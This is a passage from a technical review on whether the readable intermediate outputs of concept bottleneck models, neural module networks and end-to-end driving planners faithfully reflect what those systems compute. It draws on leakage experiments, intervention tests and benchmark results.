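Mahinpei and colleagues showed the effect of a missing concept with a small artificial task. They drew three independent numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. When their signs match, they determine the answer. When they differ, which happens half the time, the third number decides it. The true concepts therefore allow an AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concepts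 predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75.

They then gave the model a third, unlabelled value, hoping that it would encode the missing information so that the named concepts would not. Across training runs, this value predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, so it had no consistent meaning. It sometimes also contained information about the labelled concepts.

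Detecting concepts more accurately seems to help protect their meaning but doesn't guarantee it. In the jointly trained models of *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), well-detected concepts leaked significantly less than poorly detected ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied models that get their concept labels from another AI system instead of from experts, and found no strong correlation between the accuracy of concepts and their quality. They test for leakage partly by giving a classifier only the concepts that should be least useful for predicting the answer. If the classifier does better with the predicted versions of these concepts than with the true ones, the predictions contain information about the answer that these concepts shouldn't carry.

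### Is leakage always a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because most lists of concepts are incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can name in advance everything a task will need. He defines leakage as benign when the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept remains in a known part of the representation, so that a person can change it without destroying the rest.

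To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the task error when every concept is replaced with its true value. The model then has to answer well when an expert supplies the concepts, and it can use other information only to fill the gaps.

His main experiment uses the birds with 22 of the 112 attributes. One model has 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts. These values are more a bypass than a leak, since they lie outside every named concept, but the argument covers both. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. It detected the concepts about equally well, and its identifications improved when people corrected them. On average, 4.31 of a species' five largest concept weights fell on the same concepts as in the independent model. Two independent models from different training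 runs shared 4.45. Without the added loss term, the model's overlap with the independent model was only 2.01.

This is good evidence against the common claim that leakage always makes corrections fail. The results on interpretation are weaker, because the five largest weights do not show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. That contribution must be large, since the model with access to them gets another quarter of the birds right.

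Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that someone who reads a leaky model's concepts cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. However, explaining why a bird belongs to a species is different from explaining why the model chose that species. If a model decides from an incomplete list of 22 rounded concepts, they cannot explain why the bird belongs to its species, and the model will often be wrong. They still explain the model's choice, which depends only on their values, so two birds with the same values always get the same answer. In the model with 500 extra values, two such birds can get different answers, and nothing a person can read accounts for the difference.

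Success under correction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training can produce it. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of them. During training, the model sometimes receives the true concept and so gets the matching vector. It can then learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. When an expert later selects that vector, accuracy improves because of this extra information, not because of the concept's meaning. The researchers found this effect on two of five datasets, including the birds. These models also kept nearly the same accuracy on birds after losing up to 90% of their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term likewise trains a model for the test it later passes, so a good result on that test needs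 support from another.

How much this matters depends on the use. A birdwatcher may accept a partial explanation if the answer is better. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may encode signs of spread in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

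*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that information about the answer can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, provided that developers control it well, but it considers information about one concept inside another always undesirable. To find out beforehand whether the concepts are incomplete, Parisini and colleagues advise training several classifiers on the true concepts. If even the most flexible one does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and any accurate model will need additional information.

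### Do modules do the jobs they are named for?

Unlike concept models, which have one interface, neural module networks have several, and they assemble their modules differently for each question. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network builds a small program. One module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, a third counts both groups, and a last one checks whether the counts are equal. The program explains how the network got its answer only if each module does what it is named for.

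Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this on two kinds of task. In the first, a network received two photographs and a sentence and had to decide whether the sentence was true. The researchers supplied the correct program each time, so a bad parse could not cause any error. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The score, F1, combines the share of a module's selected boxes that were right with the share of the right boxes it selected. A perfect network could reach only 0.89, because the candidate boxes came from a separate detector that missed some objects.

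The first network tested was 71.2% accurate, almost the same as the 71.7% of a comparable network without modules, but its F1 score was only 0.11. In one case, the module for finding objects gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counting module still produced the correct answer of three.

The counting module could do this because it received the boxes' visual features along with their probabilities. It could find and filter objects by itself, so training put little pressure on the earlier modules to do so. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a module that only adds up the probabilities. If the count is too high, an earlier module now has to select fewer boxes to correct it. They also tried a version with under 300 parameters that accounts for overlapping boxes but has no access to their visual content.

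| Counting module and further changes | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Allows for overlap | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module seeing only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretraining on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The change to the words addresses leakage through the input. Language networks use a word's neighbours to represent it, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may already encode "red". A module meant to find all the cars could then select only the red ones, leaving nothing for the filter to remove. In one test, a module meant to find llamas selected none, apparently because the word "eating" in the sentence had affected its search and no llamas in the picture were eating. After the researchers blanked out the other words, the module found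 the llamas.

For pretraining, they used another dataset with labelled objects and trained the finding and filtering modules to match the labels. With both changes, F1 more than quadrupled, while accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. F1 was still only about half of the possible 0.89. Scores also depended heavily on how frequent an object was. Even in the best version, the average score was 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

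The second task was to answer questions about paragraphs of text. The researchers used a loss, where lower is better, to measure how much probability each module gave to the correct words in 215 questions. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the loss from 11.2 to 6.5, and the quality of the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without their own labels also improved. The loss of the general finding module, for example, fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

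Labels therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy, but letting a network bypass its usual modules could increase it. Some networks had an extra module that could take the answer straight from the text. In networks trained without correct programs, removing this module improved the loss from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Missing modules also caused problems. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, a network should find all the touchdowns and then pick the longest. Without a module for the second step, the finding module has to do both jobs, and in one passage it missed a two-yard touchdown. Parisini and colleagues found the same effect with a final module that was too simple. When a module can do too little, its neighbours end up doing part of its work, and a module that can do too much, like the first counting module, ends up doing part of theirs. In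 both cases the final answer may be right even though the modules' names don't describe what they do.

Training on the final result would favour faithful modules if they also generalised better, but the evidence for this is mixed. For images, Subramanian and colleagues found no benefit from faithfulness on longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. For text, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the model was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than".

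Rearranging modules also connects them to modules they weren't connected to in training, so it works like a swap test inside a single system. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) reviews one such experiment, in which a module network failed on new types of question even with the correct programs. A later design that passed smaller vectors between its modules succeeded almost everywhere, but it differed in several other ways, so the smaller interface may not be the reason. The paper also describes a network for marking objects in images. Its modules exchanged large, unrestricted arrays of numbers and still mostly did their intended jobs, though one had turned into a preprocessing step. Restricting what modules can do is therefore not the only way to keep them faithful. Restrictions also leave modules less capacity to learn new things, and extra labels have to be collected or generated.

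## Do perception outputs stay accurate when a driving stack is trained end to end?

Driving stacks supervise their interfaces on a much larger scale than concept models do. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) introduced UniAD, which has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting how objects will move, predicting which areas they will occupy, and planning. The training loss still uses human labels for objects and road markings when all the modules train together.

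However, the tracking module passes the motion module vectors called queries, not boxes. Each query represents one object and, in UniAD, has 256 numbers. A small output network computes a readable box from the query, while the motion module receives the query itself. The labels therefore require that the correct box can be computed from the query, but they don't limit what else the query contains.

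### Perception first, then everything together

Hu and colleagues train UniAD in two stages. They first train the tracking and mapping modules together for 6 epochs (passes through the data), then train all the modules together for 20. They found this more stable than training all the modules together from the start. According to the slides for Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* talk, the encoder that turns camera images into a bird's-eye view stays frozen in the second stage, while the perception modules continue to learn.

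SparseDrive, from Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseDrive*, follows the same order but freezes nothing in the second stage. Its loss is

L = L_det + L_map + L_motion + L_plan + L_depth

The detection and map terms supervise the interface, and the depth term is there to stabilise training. *DriveMamba* (2026) minimises a similar sum in a single stage, with weights that keep the terms at about the same magnitude. Two-stage systems are more useful for studying joint training, because researchers can measure perception after each stage.

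Most of these measurements use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long. The main metrics are as follows.

- Mean average precision (mAP) measures detection. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, and mAP averages it over ten classes of object. A perfect detector scores 1.
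- The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in the boxes' position, size, heading, velocity and attributes.
- Average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA) deducts points for missed objects, false detections and identity switches. The best score is again 1.
- An identity switch happens when the tracker gives a new identity number to an object that it was already following.
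- Intersection over union (IoU) measures UniAD's maps. It divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area that they cover. SparseDrive draws its maps as lines, so researchers use mAP for those too.

### Scores before and after joint training

Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Merge*, reproduced both systems and measured them after each stage.

| Measure | UniAD, stage 1 | UniAD, stage 2 | SparseDrive, stage 1 | SparseDrive, stage 2 |
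|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| Detection (NDS) | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.531 | 0.523 |
| Tracking (AMOTA) | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| Identity switches | 816 | 1,381 | 602 | 559 |
| Lanes (IoU) | 0.293 | 0.312 | – | – |
| Drivable area (IoU) | 0.650 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Map lines (mAP) | – | – | 0.562 | 0.549 |

Detection became slightly less accurate in both UniAD and SparseDrive, and tracking scores fell by about 5%. All of UniAD's map scores rose, while SparseDrive's average map score fell, mostly because its score for pedestrian crossings dropped from 0.533 to 0.494. SparseDrive's score for road boundaries rose slightly.

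The second stage also gives the perception modules more training, which may be the only reason UniAD's maps improved. Its detection and tracking got worse despite the extra training. Training only perception in the second stage would separate the effect of extra training from that of end-to-end training, but Shen and colleagues don't report such a test.

The 69% rise in UniAD's identity switches is hard to interpret because this count varies a great deal between experiments. When Hu and colleagues added the planner to a version of UniAD that already had every other module, identity switches fell from 1,057 to 641. Shen and colleagues found that the count also depends on how many consecutive camera frames the system receives in training. It was 1,381 with three frames in both stages, 956 with five in the first and three in the second, and 885 with five in both. Sun and colleagues report 886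 switches for the smaller SparseDrive model, while the reproduction had 559 with almost the same detection scores.

The fall in tracking accuracy is more consistent. *DualAD* (Doll, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2024) represents moving objects with queries and the fixed surroundings with a separate grid. Joint training reduced its tracking accuracy from 0.551 to 0.526 and its detection mAP from 0.495 to 0.481. Its four map scores also fell, each by less than one percentage point. The paper also lists scores from UniAD's official code repository, where tracking accuracy fell from 0.393 to 0.363 and the map scores hardly changed. The improvement in UniAD's maps may therefore be specific to the reproduction.

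Hu and colleagues concluded that UniAD had no substantial loss in perception. In their experiments, tracking scored 0.348 when trained alone, 0.355 when trained with mapping, and 0.358 in the complete system. But 0.355 is well below the 0.393 that the official repository gives for the first stage, so whether joint training seems to harm perception depends on the baseline. Shen and colleagues' comparison is more careful in one respect, because it uses the same number of frames in both stages. The official version drops from five frames to three, which by itself lowers the perception scores.

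A small loss in tracking accuracy therefore seems real, at least for these three systems. They are research models that rely on cameras and a modest public dataset. Commercial systems with other sensors and more data could lose more accuracy, less or none.

### One vector for appearance and motion

Shen and colleagues think the loss arises because one vector has to hold two kinds of information. The system needs information about a cyclist's appearance to recognise them, and about their past motion to predict their path. In the first stage, a rough velocity is enough, because the tracker only has to find the same object in the next frame. In the second stage, the motion module has to predict twelve steps, or six seconds, from the same 256 numbers. Motion information then takes up space in the vector that was previously used for recognition.

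To test this, they used SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to calculate how much each of the 256 numbers contributed to an object's predicted category. The contributions were fairly even after the first stage, but after joint training a smaller group of numbers accounted for more of the total.

This fits their account but doesn't prove it, because it shows only that recognition came to rely on fewer numbers, not that the remaining numbers encode motion. DualAD's results also fit. The system separates objects from the road but still uses one vector for an object's appearance and motion, and its tracking accuracy fell by 4.5%, almost as much as in the other two systems.

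### Two vectors that exchange positions

Their remedy, DMAD, gives each object two vectors. An object query provides the category, position, size and heading, and a motion query provides the past and future path. The system calculates velocity from the points along that path, so the object query doesn't have to learn it.

The two vectors exchange only positions, which are readable as coordinates. In each layer, the detector's estimate of the object's position determines where the motion query samples the sensor features. The motion query's prediction for the next moment then determines where the object query samples them in the next frame. No gradients pass through these exchanges, so an error in the planned path cannot change the object query by this route. But both vectors still use the same sensor features, where the tasks can interfere with each other.

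DMAD also lets the vectors for objects and road elements exchange information, because both describe the visible scene. The next table compares the original systems with their DMAD versions after joint training. The planning scores come from recorded drives, so the car never follows the planned path. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

| Measure | UniAD | With DMAD | SparseDrive | With DMAD |
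|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | 0.377 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.427 |
| Tracking (AMOTA) | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.376 | 0.395 |
| Identity switches | 1,381 | 767 | 559 | 571 |
| Path error | 0.784 m | 0.625 m | 0.643 m | 0.643 m |
| Collision rate | 0.150% | 0.127% | 0.097% | 0.093% |

Joint training now had almost no effect on tracking, which went from 0.394 to 0.393 in the UniAD version of DMAD and from 0.396 to 0.395 in the SparseDrive version. The SHAP values also stayed similar across the two stages. DMAD follows the same two-stage schedule, so these results make it less likely that longer training alone caused the original performance losses.

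The comparison is imperfect, however. DMAD's first stage already includes a simple form of motion prediction, because its tracker needs predicted positions. Learning motion could therefore have lowered the "before" score somewhat, although that score is still higher than UniAD's.

Separating the vectors also accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding only the exchange between objects and road elements raised UniAD's final tracking accuracy from 0.354 to 0.382, and adding only the motion queries raised it to 0.387. But when Shen and colleagues used both and removed the exchange of positions, accuracy fell to 0.339, below the original UniAD's. Predicting motion can therefore help tracking if the prediction reaches the tracker in a suitable form.

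Another experiment shows a direct conflict between tracking and planning. The researchers varied how far ahead DMAD's simple motion prediction had to look.

| Prediction horizon | Tracking (AMOTA) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.400 | 0.220% |
| 4 seconds | 0.393 | 0.127% |
| 6 seconds | 0.384 | 0.117% |

A longer horizon made tracking less accurate and planned paths safer. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the shared bird's-eye features, which must hold more information about motion when the horizon is longer. Separate queries cannot prevent this conflict, because both kinds of query depend on the same features.

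### Do the tasks have to compete?

Conflict between tasks is still an open problem. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists it among the difficulties that frequently undermine reliability. Yet the tasks also help each other. In UniAD, a planner that trained without any of the intermediate tasks had a path error of 1.131 m and a collision rate of 0.773%. With all the tasks, these fell to 1.004 m and 0.430%. (Hu and colleagues calculate the scores differently from Shen and colleagues, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

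*UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refines boxes, map lines and planned paths together in one decoder. Moving from separate perception and planning to a shared decoder raised a combined score for safety, progress and comfort from 86.7 to 89.5 out of 100. The finished system also had better perception scores than the smaller SparseDrive model, with 0.419 against 0.386 for tracking and 0.596 against 0.551 for map lines. Joint training is therefore compatible with accurate perception, but the comparison can't show that planning made perception better, because the two systems have different designs and Zhao and colleagues don't test perception before and after adding planning to the training.

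In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) look for the conflict in a network's parameters. They took a small model for robots that move through crowds, trained one copy to predict people's movements and another to plan the robot's path, and marked the parameters that changed most in each. When they marked the top 10% in each copy, 8.35% of all marked parameters were in both sets. With the top 50%, the overlap was 39.25%.

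They interpret this increase as growing conflict, but most of it would occur even if the parameters were selected at random. Two random halves of the parameters would share a quarter of all parameters and together cover three quarters, an overlap of 33.3%. For two random tenths, the overlap would be 5.3%. The measured overlap is only slightly above chance.

A second experiment is more convincing. Seo and colleagues forced the two tasks to share parameters and kept the other training settings fixed. As the overlap rose from 0 to 30%, planning error grew by 14% and prediction error by 10%.

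Seo and colleagues then applied their remedy, which gives each task its own parameters before merging the copies, to a driving model called HiP-AD. Detection mAP rose from 0.662 to 0.674 and the driving score in simulation rose from 85.9 to 86.6, though errors in the boxes' positions grew slightly. These results support the idea that perception and planning can interfere with each other. They don't test Shen and colleagues' explanation that detection and motion prediction compete for space in the object query, because Seo and colleagues put those two tasks in the same group.

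### Less accurate boxes can still mean the same thing

Joint training made the perception outputs in these systems less accurate but did not change their meaning. UniAD's detector, for example, lost only 0.005 mAP. If joint training had made it swap the labels "cyclist" and "pedestrian", average precision for both classes would have fallen to nearly zero. Those are two of the ten classes, so if both had been about as accurate as the average class, mAP would have dropped by about 0.08.

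The detection labels probably keep the boxes accurate, but they apply only to the box. If Shen and colleagues are right, joint training also added information about future motion to the object query, and the box doesn't show it. Accuracy scores would reveal this leakage only if it took up so much space in the query that the boxes got worse.

Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether the boxes are good enough for driving. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed SparseDrive's detection loss to give more weight to the part of an object closest to the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though NDS fell from 0.524 to 0.515 and tracking accuracy from 0.370 to 0.362. The standard scores can drop slightly while planning becomes safer because they treat a box that is too far away the same as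 one that is too close.

The new loss gives a smaller penalty to boxes that are too close. If the detector learns to place boxes too close, a box becomes a cautious estimate of which space to avoid, and an engineer who later replaces the detector would need to know that. Here the developers can at least document the change, because they chose it and wrote it into the loss.

Even a perfect detection score wouldn't show that the planner uses the bounding boxes. UniAD's planner works from a vector for the car itself, the bird's-eye features and the predicted occupancy. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which it planned a reasonable path although the tracker had missed objects or got their heading badly wrong. They present this as recovery from an earlier error, but a person who checked only the boxes would not have known what the planner was responding to.

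## Does the planner use the outputs that people can read?

UniAD's planner doesn't receive the tracker's boxes, so it could plan a reasonable path around an object that the tracker had missed. Few planners of this kind receive them. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compared the inputs of four planners and found that only one relied mainly on readable outputs.

UniAD's planner takes as input vectors from the perception modules and the bird's-eye-view features, a grid of vectors that describes the scene from above. The only readable output that affects the path is the occupancy module's map of areas it predicts will be occupied. A separate optimisation step uses this map to adjust the path after the network has proposed it. VAD, also from 2023, gives its planner vectors from the perception modules too, but has no occupancy map. OccNet, from the same year, is the exception,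 because its planner uses the final outputs of the perception modules. PARA-Drive's planner receives the bird's-eye-view features and information about the car itself, such as the navigation command, and nothing from the other modules.

### How a correct box can have no effect

Let z stand for the features inside such a system, h for the small output network that computes the boxes b, and g for the planner that computes the path a. Then

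b = h(z) and a = g(z)

If a tester deletes the cyclist from b, neither z nor the path changes. In a conventional stack, where a = g(b), the same edit would change the planner's input.

To a passenger, the two designs would usually look alike. A box appears around the cyclist and the car brakes, because both follow from z. The difference matters when something goes wrong:

- If z contains no trace of the cyclist, the box is missing and the car probably won't brake. The missing box is then a useful warning.
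- If h makes the mistake, the box is missing but the car brakes anyway. An engineer who looks for the earliest error after a crash could blame this missing box for a manoeuvre it had no part in.
- If g makes the mistake, the screen shows a perfect box and the car drives into the cyclist.

### Planning from boxes instead of vectors

Weng and colleagues started from UniAD and changed its connections one at a time. They measured collision rates and path errors over three seconds on recorded drives from nuScenes. They also corrected several faults in earlier evaluations, one of which caused collisions to be counted even for the human driver's own path, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the previous section. On their measures, UniAD had a collision rate of 0.40% and a path error of 0.83 m.

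Removing the optimisation step, the only influence on UniAD's path that people could read, reduced the collision rate to 0.16%. Weng and colleagues explain that the step was not part of training and often produced zigzag paths near several objects. When they also removed a connection between the mapping and motion modules, the collision rate fell to 0.13% and the path error to 0.53 m.

Giving this improved planner a readable map or occupancy grid as an extra input made almost no difference, presumably because the bird's-eye-view features already contained the same information. To find out how much each output could contribute by itself, the researchers removed those features, leaving the planner with only the navigation command and one other input.

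| Input besides the command | Collision rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
| Boxes from the motion module | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Vectors from the motion module | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Readable map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Vectors from the mapping module | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Readable occupancy grid | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Vectors from the occupancy module | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

The planner does far better with the boxes than with nothing, so it can learn to use them. But giving it the underlying vectors cuts the collision rate by another factor of seven, and it then does almost as well as with all its features.

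A planner that had only the mapping module's vectors did nearly as well as the best version, which is odd because a map of lanes and crossings shows neither other vehicles nor the car's own speed. A likely explanation comes from AD-MLP, a planner without cameras that predicts the path from the car's own recent motion. It had a collision rate of 0.20% and a path error of 0.56 m, almost the same as the planner with the mapping vectors. Those vectors may therefore have carried the car's speed, or perhaps the positions of other vehicles. Either would be leakage, because the module's labels cover only the road.

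AD-MLP's success also shows that good scores on these measures are easy to get, since most nuScenes recordings show a car going straight ahead. On 686 frames with turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate rose to 0.94%, compared with 0.05% for a version of PARA-Drive that had the same information about the car's motion.

### Modules that matter only during training

Weng and colleagues tested whether the other modules still matter when the planner doesn't read their outputs. They left out one module at a time during training. In every row of the next table, the planner reads only the bird's-eye-view features. The last two columns show how often the planned path left the road and how often it was outside the lane that the human driver used.

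| Modules trained with the planner | Collision rate | Path error | Off road | Off lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, motion and occupancy | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Without mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Without occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Without motion prediction | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Leaving out occupancy prediction tripled the collision rate, although the planner never receives an occupancy grid. The module helps because its labels shape the shared features. To predict which areas will be occupied, the encoder has to represent where vehicles are going, and the planner can use that information. The need for a module also depends on which other inputs the planner receives. When the planner also received the motion module's vectors, training without occupancy prediction gave a collision rate of only 0.14%.

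After training, these modules don't affect the planned path, so PARA-Drive can switch them off while driving, which makes it 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Its collision rate of 0.17% and path error of 0.56 m were the best at the time, compared with 0.40% and 0.83 m for UniAD and 0.30% and 0.78 m for VAD. The outputs that people can read are also about as good as UniAD's, with a detection mAP of 0.37 against 0.38.

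Weng and colleagues say that the design doesn't compromise interpretability, since a developer can switch the modules back on for safety checks or for display. This is partly right for safety checks. A monitor could reject any path that runs through a detected object, even if the planner didn't use that detection. But the planner and the check depend on the same features, so a cyclist missing from the features will probably be missing from the check too. The display is much weaker as an explanation of the path, because no edit to it would change what the car does.

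### Editing maps and traffic lights

Other planners receive both readable and latent inputs, and only an intervention can show which of them matter. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes such a planner, built for the CARLA driving simulator. It takes bird's-eye-view features from cameras and a laser scanner, together with a structured list of obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, map elements and route information. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the car drive. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

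| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Lane-level route | 20.64 |

They then edited inputs instead of deleting them. Adding noise to the map or hiding parts of it did not noticeably increase how often the car left the road or got stuck. But when they changed a green light to red, the car slowed down and stopped before the line. A false speed reading of 10 m/s made it accelerate, though it still avoided obstacles. The paper gives no numbers for these edits.

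The same planner thus makes almost no use of one readable input but depends on another. Li and colleagues suggest that the bird's-eye-view features already contain enough information about the road, which would make the map redundant. The colour of a traffic light may be harder to recover from those features.

Redundancy also makes a null result hard to interpret. Changing only the route or only the target point had little effect on the car, but changing both together could make it drive in the wrong direction. If two inputs carry the same information, a planner may use both and still not respond when a tester edits one. The high score without the obstacle list therefore doesn't rule out that the planner uses the list when it is available. Li and colleagues found that the planned path became more sensitive to the list when an obstacle was ahead. Hiding inputs at random during training probably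 also made the planner more robust to a missing input.

The structured inputs came directly from the simulator and were always correct. A planner that learns alongside a real detector, which makes errors, might rely on such inputs less. And since no module produced the inputs, joint training could not change their meaning.

### Changing a prediction inside the network

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether plans respond to internal predictions about other vehicles. Their models receive recorded positions and speeds, not camera images, and have no readable prediction to edit. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input, to predict which square of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. Each square is 12.5 m wide.

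A probe for a square l has a weight vector w_l, which points in the direction that makes the probe favour that square. To change the prediction for one vehicle, the researchers add this direction to its vector g:

g′ = g + αw_l

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and the researchers averaged w_l over the time horizons. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and another probe read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some scenes they moved the predicted vehicle, for instance into the car's path, so that the plan had to adapt. In others they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

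The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for a model that imitates human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a model that predicts the movements of many vehicles. Plans therefore respond to predictions about other traffic, but the response depends on the kind of edit. The imitation model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15. The reinforcement learning model sped up in 11 of 16. Testing only route changes would have overestimated how well the imitation model uses its predictions.

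These figures are less direct evidence than watching a car brake in a simulator. The researchers read the plan with a probe, which can miss small changes because its squares are 12.5 m wide. The probe for other vehicles was also poor, with an F1 score that stayed below 10% for the imitation model, so the direction the researchers added may not correspond closely to the network's own prediction. They compared the edits with random ones only in individual examples, so it is difficult to say how often a random edit of the same size would have changed the plan.

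Jeon and colleagues also found that, before collisions, the signal for the dangerous area near the car became strong only in the last second. Even an accurate display of these predictions would have given a safety driver very little warning.

### Which vehicles should affect the path?

An intervention shows that a vehicle affects the path but not whether it should. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, add an outside standard based on physics. For each detected object they calculate a relevance score

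ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

where c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object overlaps with the corridor the car will drive through, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object. A parked car far from the corridor scores close to 0.

In a test of SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames, the vector for each of 4,016 detected objects was set to zero, and the planner was run again to measure the relative change in its path. Removing a relevant object (ρ of at least 0.6) changed the path by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one (ρ below 0.2), a ratio of about 9.5. This is good evidence that SparseDrive's planner responds to the right parts of the scene.

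However, some irrelevant objects did affect the path. In an average frame, the most influential one changed it by 0.048, as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of many values against an average. Each frame had about fifty detections, nearly all of them irrelevant, so the largest effect would stand out by chance alone. Relevant objects were also rare, with only 64 in a related analysis of the same frames.

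Guo and colleagues also built an artificial test with 400 scenes and a planner programmed to brake for mailboxes. Flagging every object with a large influence found most of the mailboxes and other false cues, but only 34% of flagged objects were false cues, because real hazards also have a large influence. Adding the physics score raised that share to 95%.

The method depends on the readable outputs in a way that the planner doesn't. It calculates ρ from the boxes but measures influence by removing vectors. If a detector put a cyclist's box five metres to the side, the method could classify the planner's justified reaction to the cyclist as a false one. It also can't assess the planner's reaction to an object that the detector never reports.

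In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for unjustified influences without using boxes. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal vectors into easier-to-interpret features, on two recent planners, GTRS and iPad. Features that respond to a car ahead affected GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often stop at red lights. A feature could also be strongly active but contribute little to the chosen path, so finding a traffic-light feature in a network doesn't prove that the planner used it. In iPad, removing the rear camera did not change the features.

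### A controller that reads positions

These difficulties seem to come from letting the planner read vectors. An obvious alternative is to pass it a physical quantity and use a fixed formula for the next step. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, did this for a small self-driving race car. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from a laser scan and the previous estimate. A controller compares the estimate with a planned line and calculates the steering angle

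δ = k_h · e_head + arctan(k_e · e_cross / v)

where e_head is the error in heading, e_cross the distance from the line, v the speed, and k_h and k_e are constants that set how strongly the controller reacts. This interface passes an intervention test by design, since anyone can work out what a different position would do to the steering.

Jahncke and Betz first trained the network to estimate the true position. They then trained it on the driving result, with the loss

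L = α · e_cross² + β · |θ_t − 2θ_(t−1) + θ_(t−2)| + γ · L_loc

The middle term penalises abrupt changes in the heading θ. The last term, L_loc, is the error of the position estimate and provides the interface supervision. The researchers left it out in five of the six test scenarios and gave it a weight of 0.005 in the sixth.

After this training, the car's average distance from the line fell in every scenario, by 45.61% on average. In one scenario, it fell from 30.66 cm to 12.15 cm, and from 30.1 cm to 10.0 cm when the researchers drove the real car.

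The formula shows how a false position can help. Suppose the car is 10 cm to the left of the line, moving at 4 m/s, and k_e is hand-tuned to 1.8. With a correct estimate, the second term steers the car back by about 2.6 degrees. If the network outputs 20 cm instead, the correction is about 5.1 degrees and the car returns to the line sooner. This exaggeration lowers the loss even if the original estimate was perfect, because the loss measures only where the car ends up a moment later.

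The false report also has the same effect as changing the controller. The formula contains only the product of k_e and e_cross, so doubling the reported distance is equivalent to doubling k_e, which is another case of the relabelling problem. In one experiment, Jahncke and Betz trained the network and the constants together. How much of the correction should come from each can't then be determined from the driving result alone.

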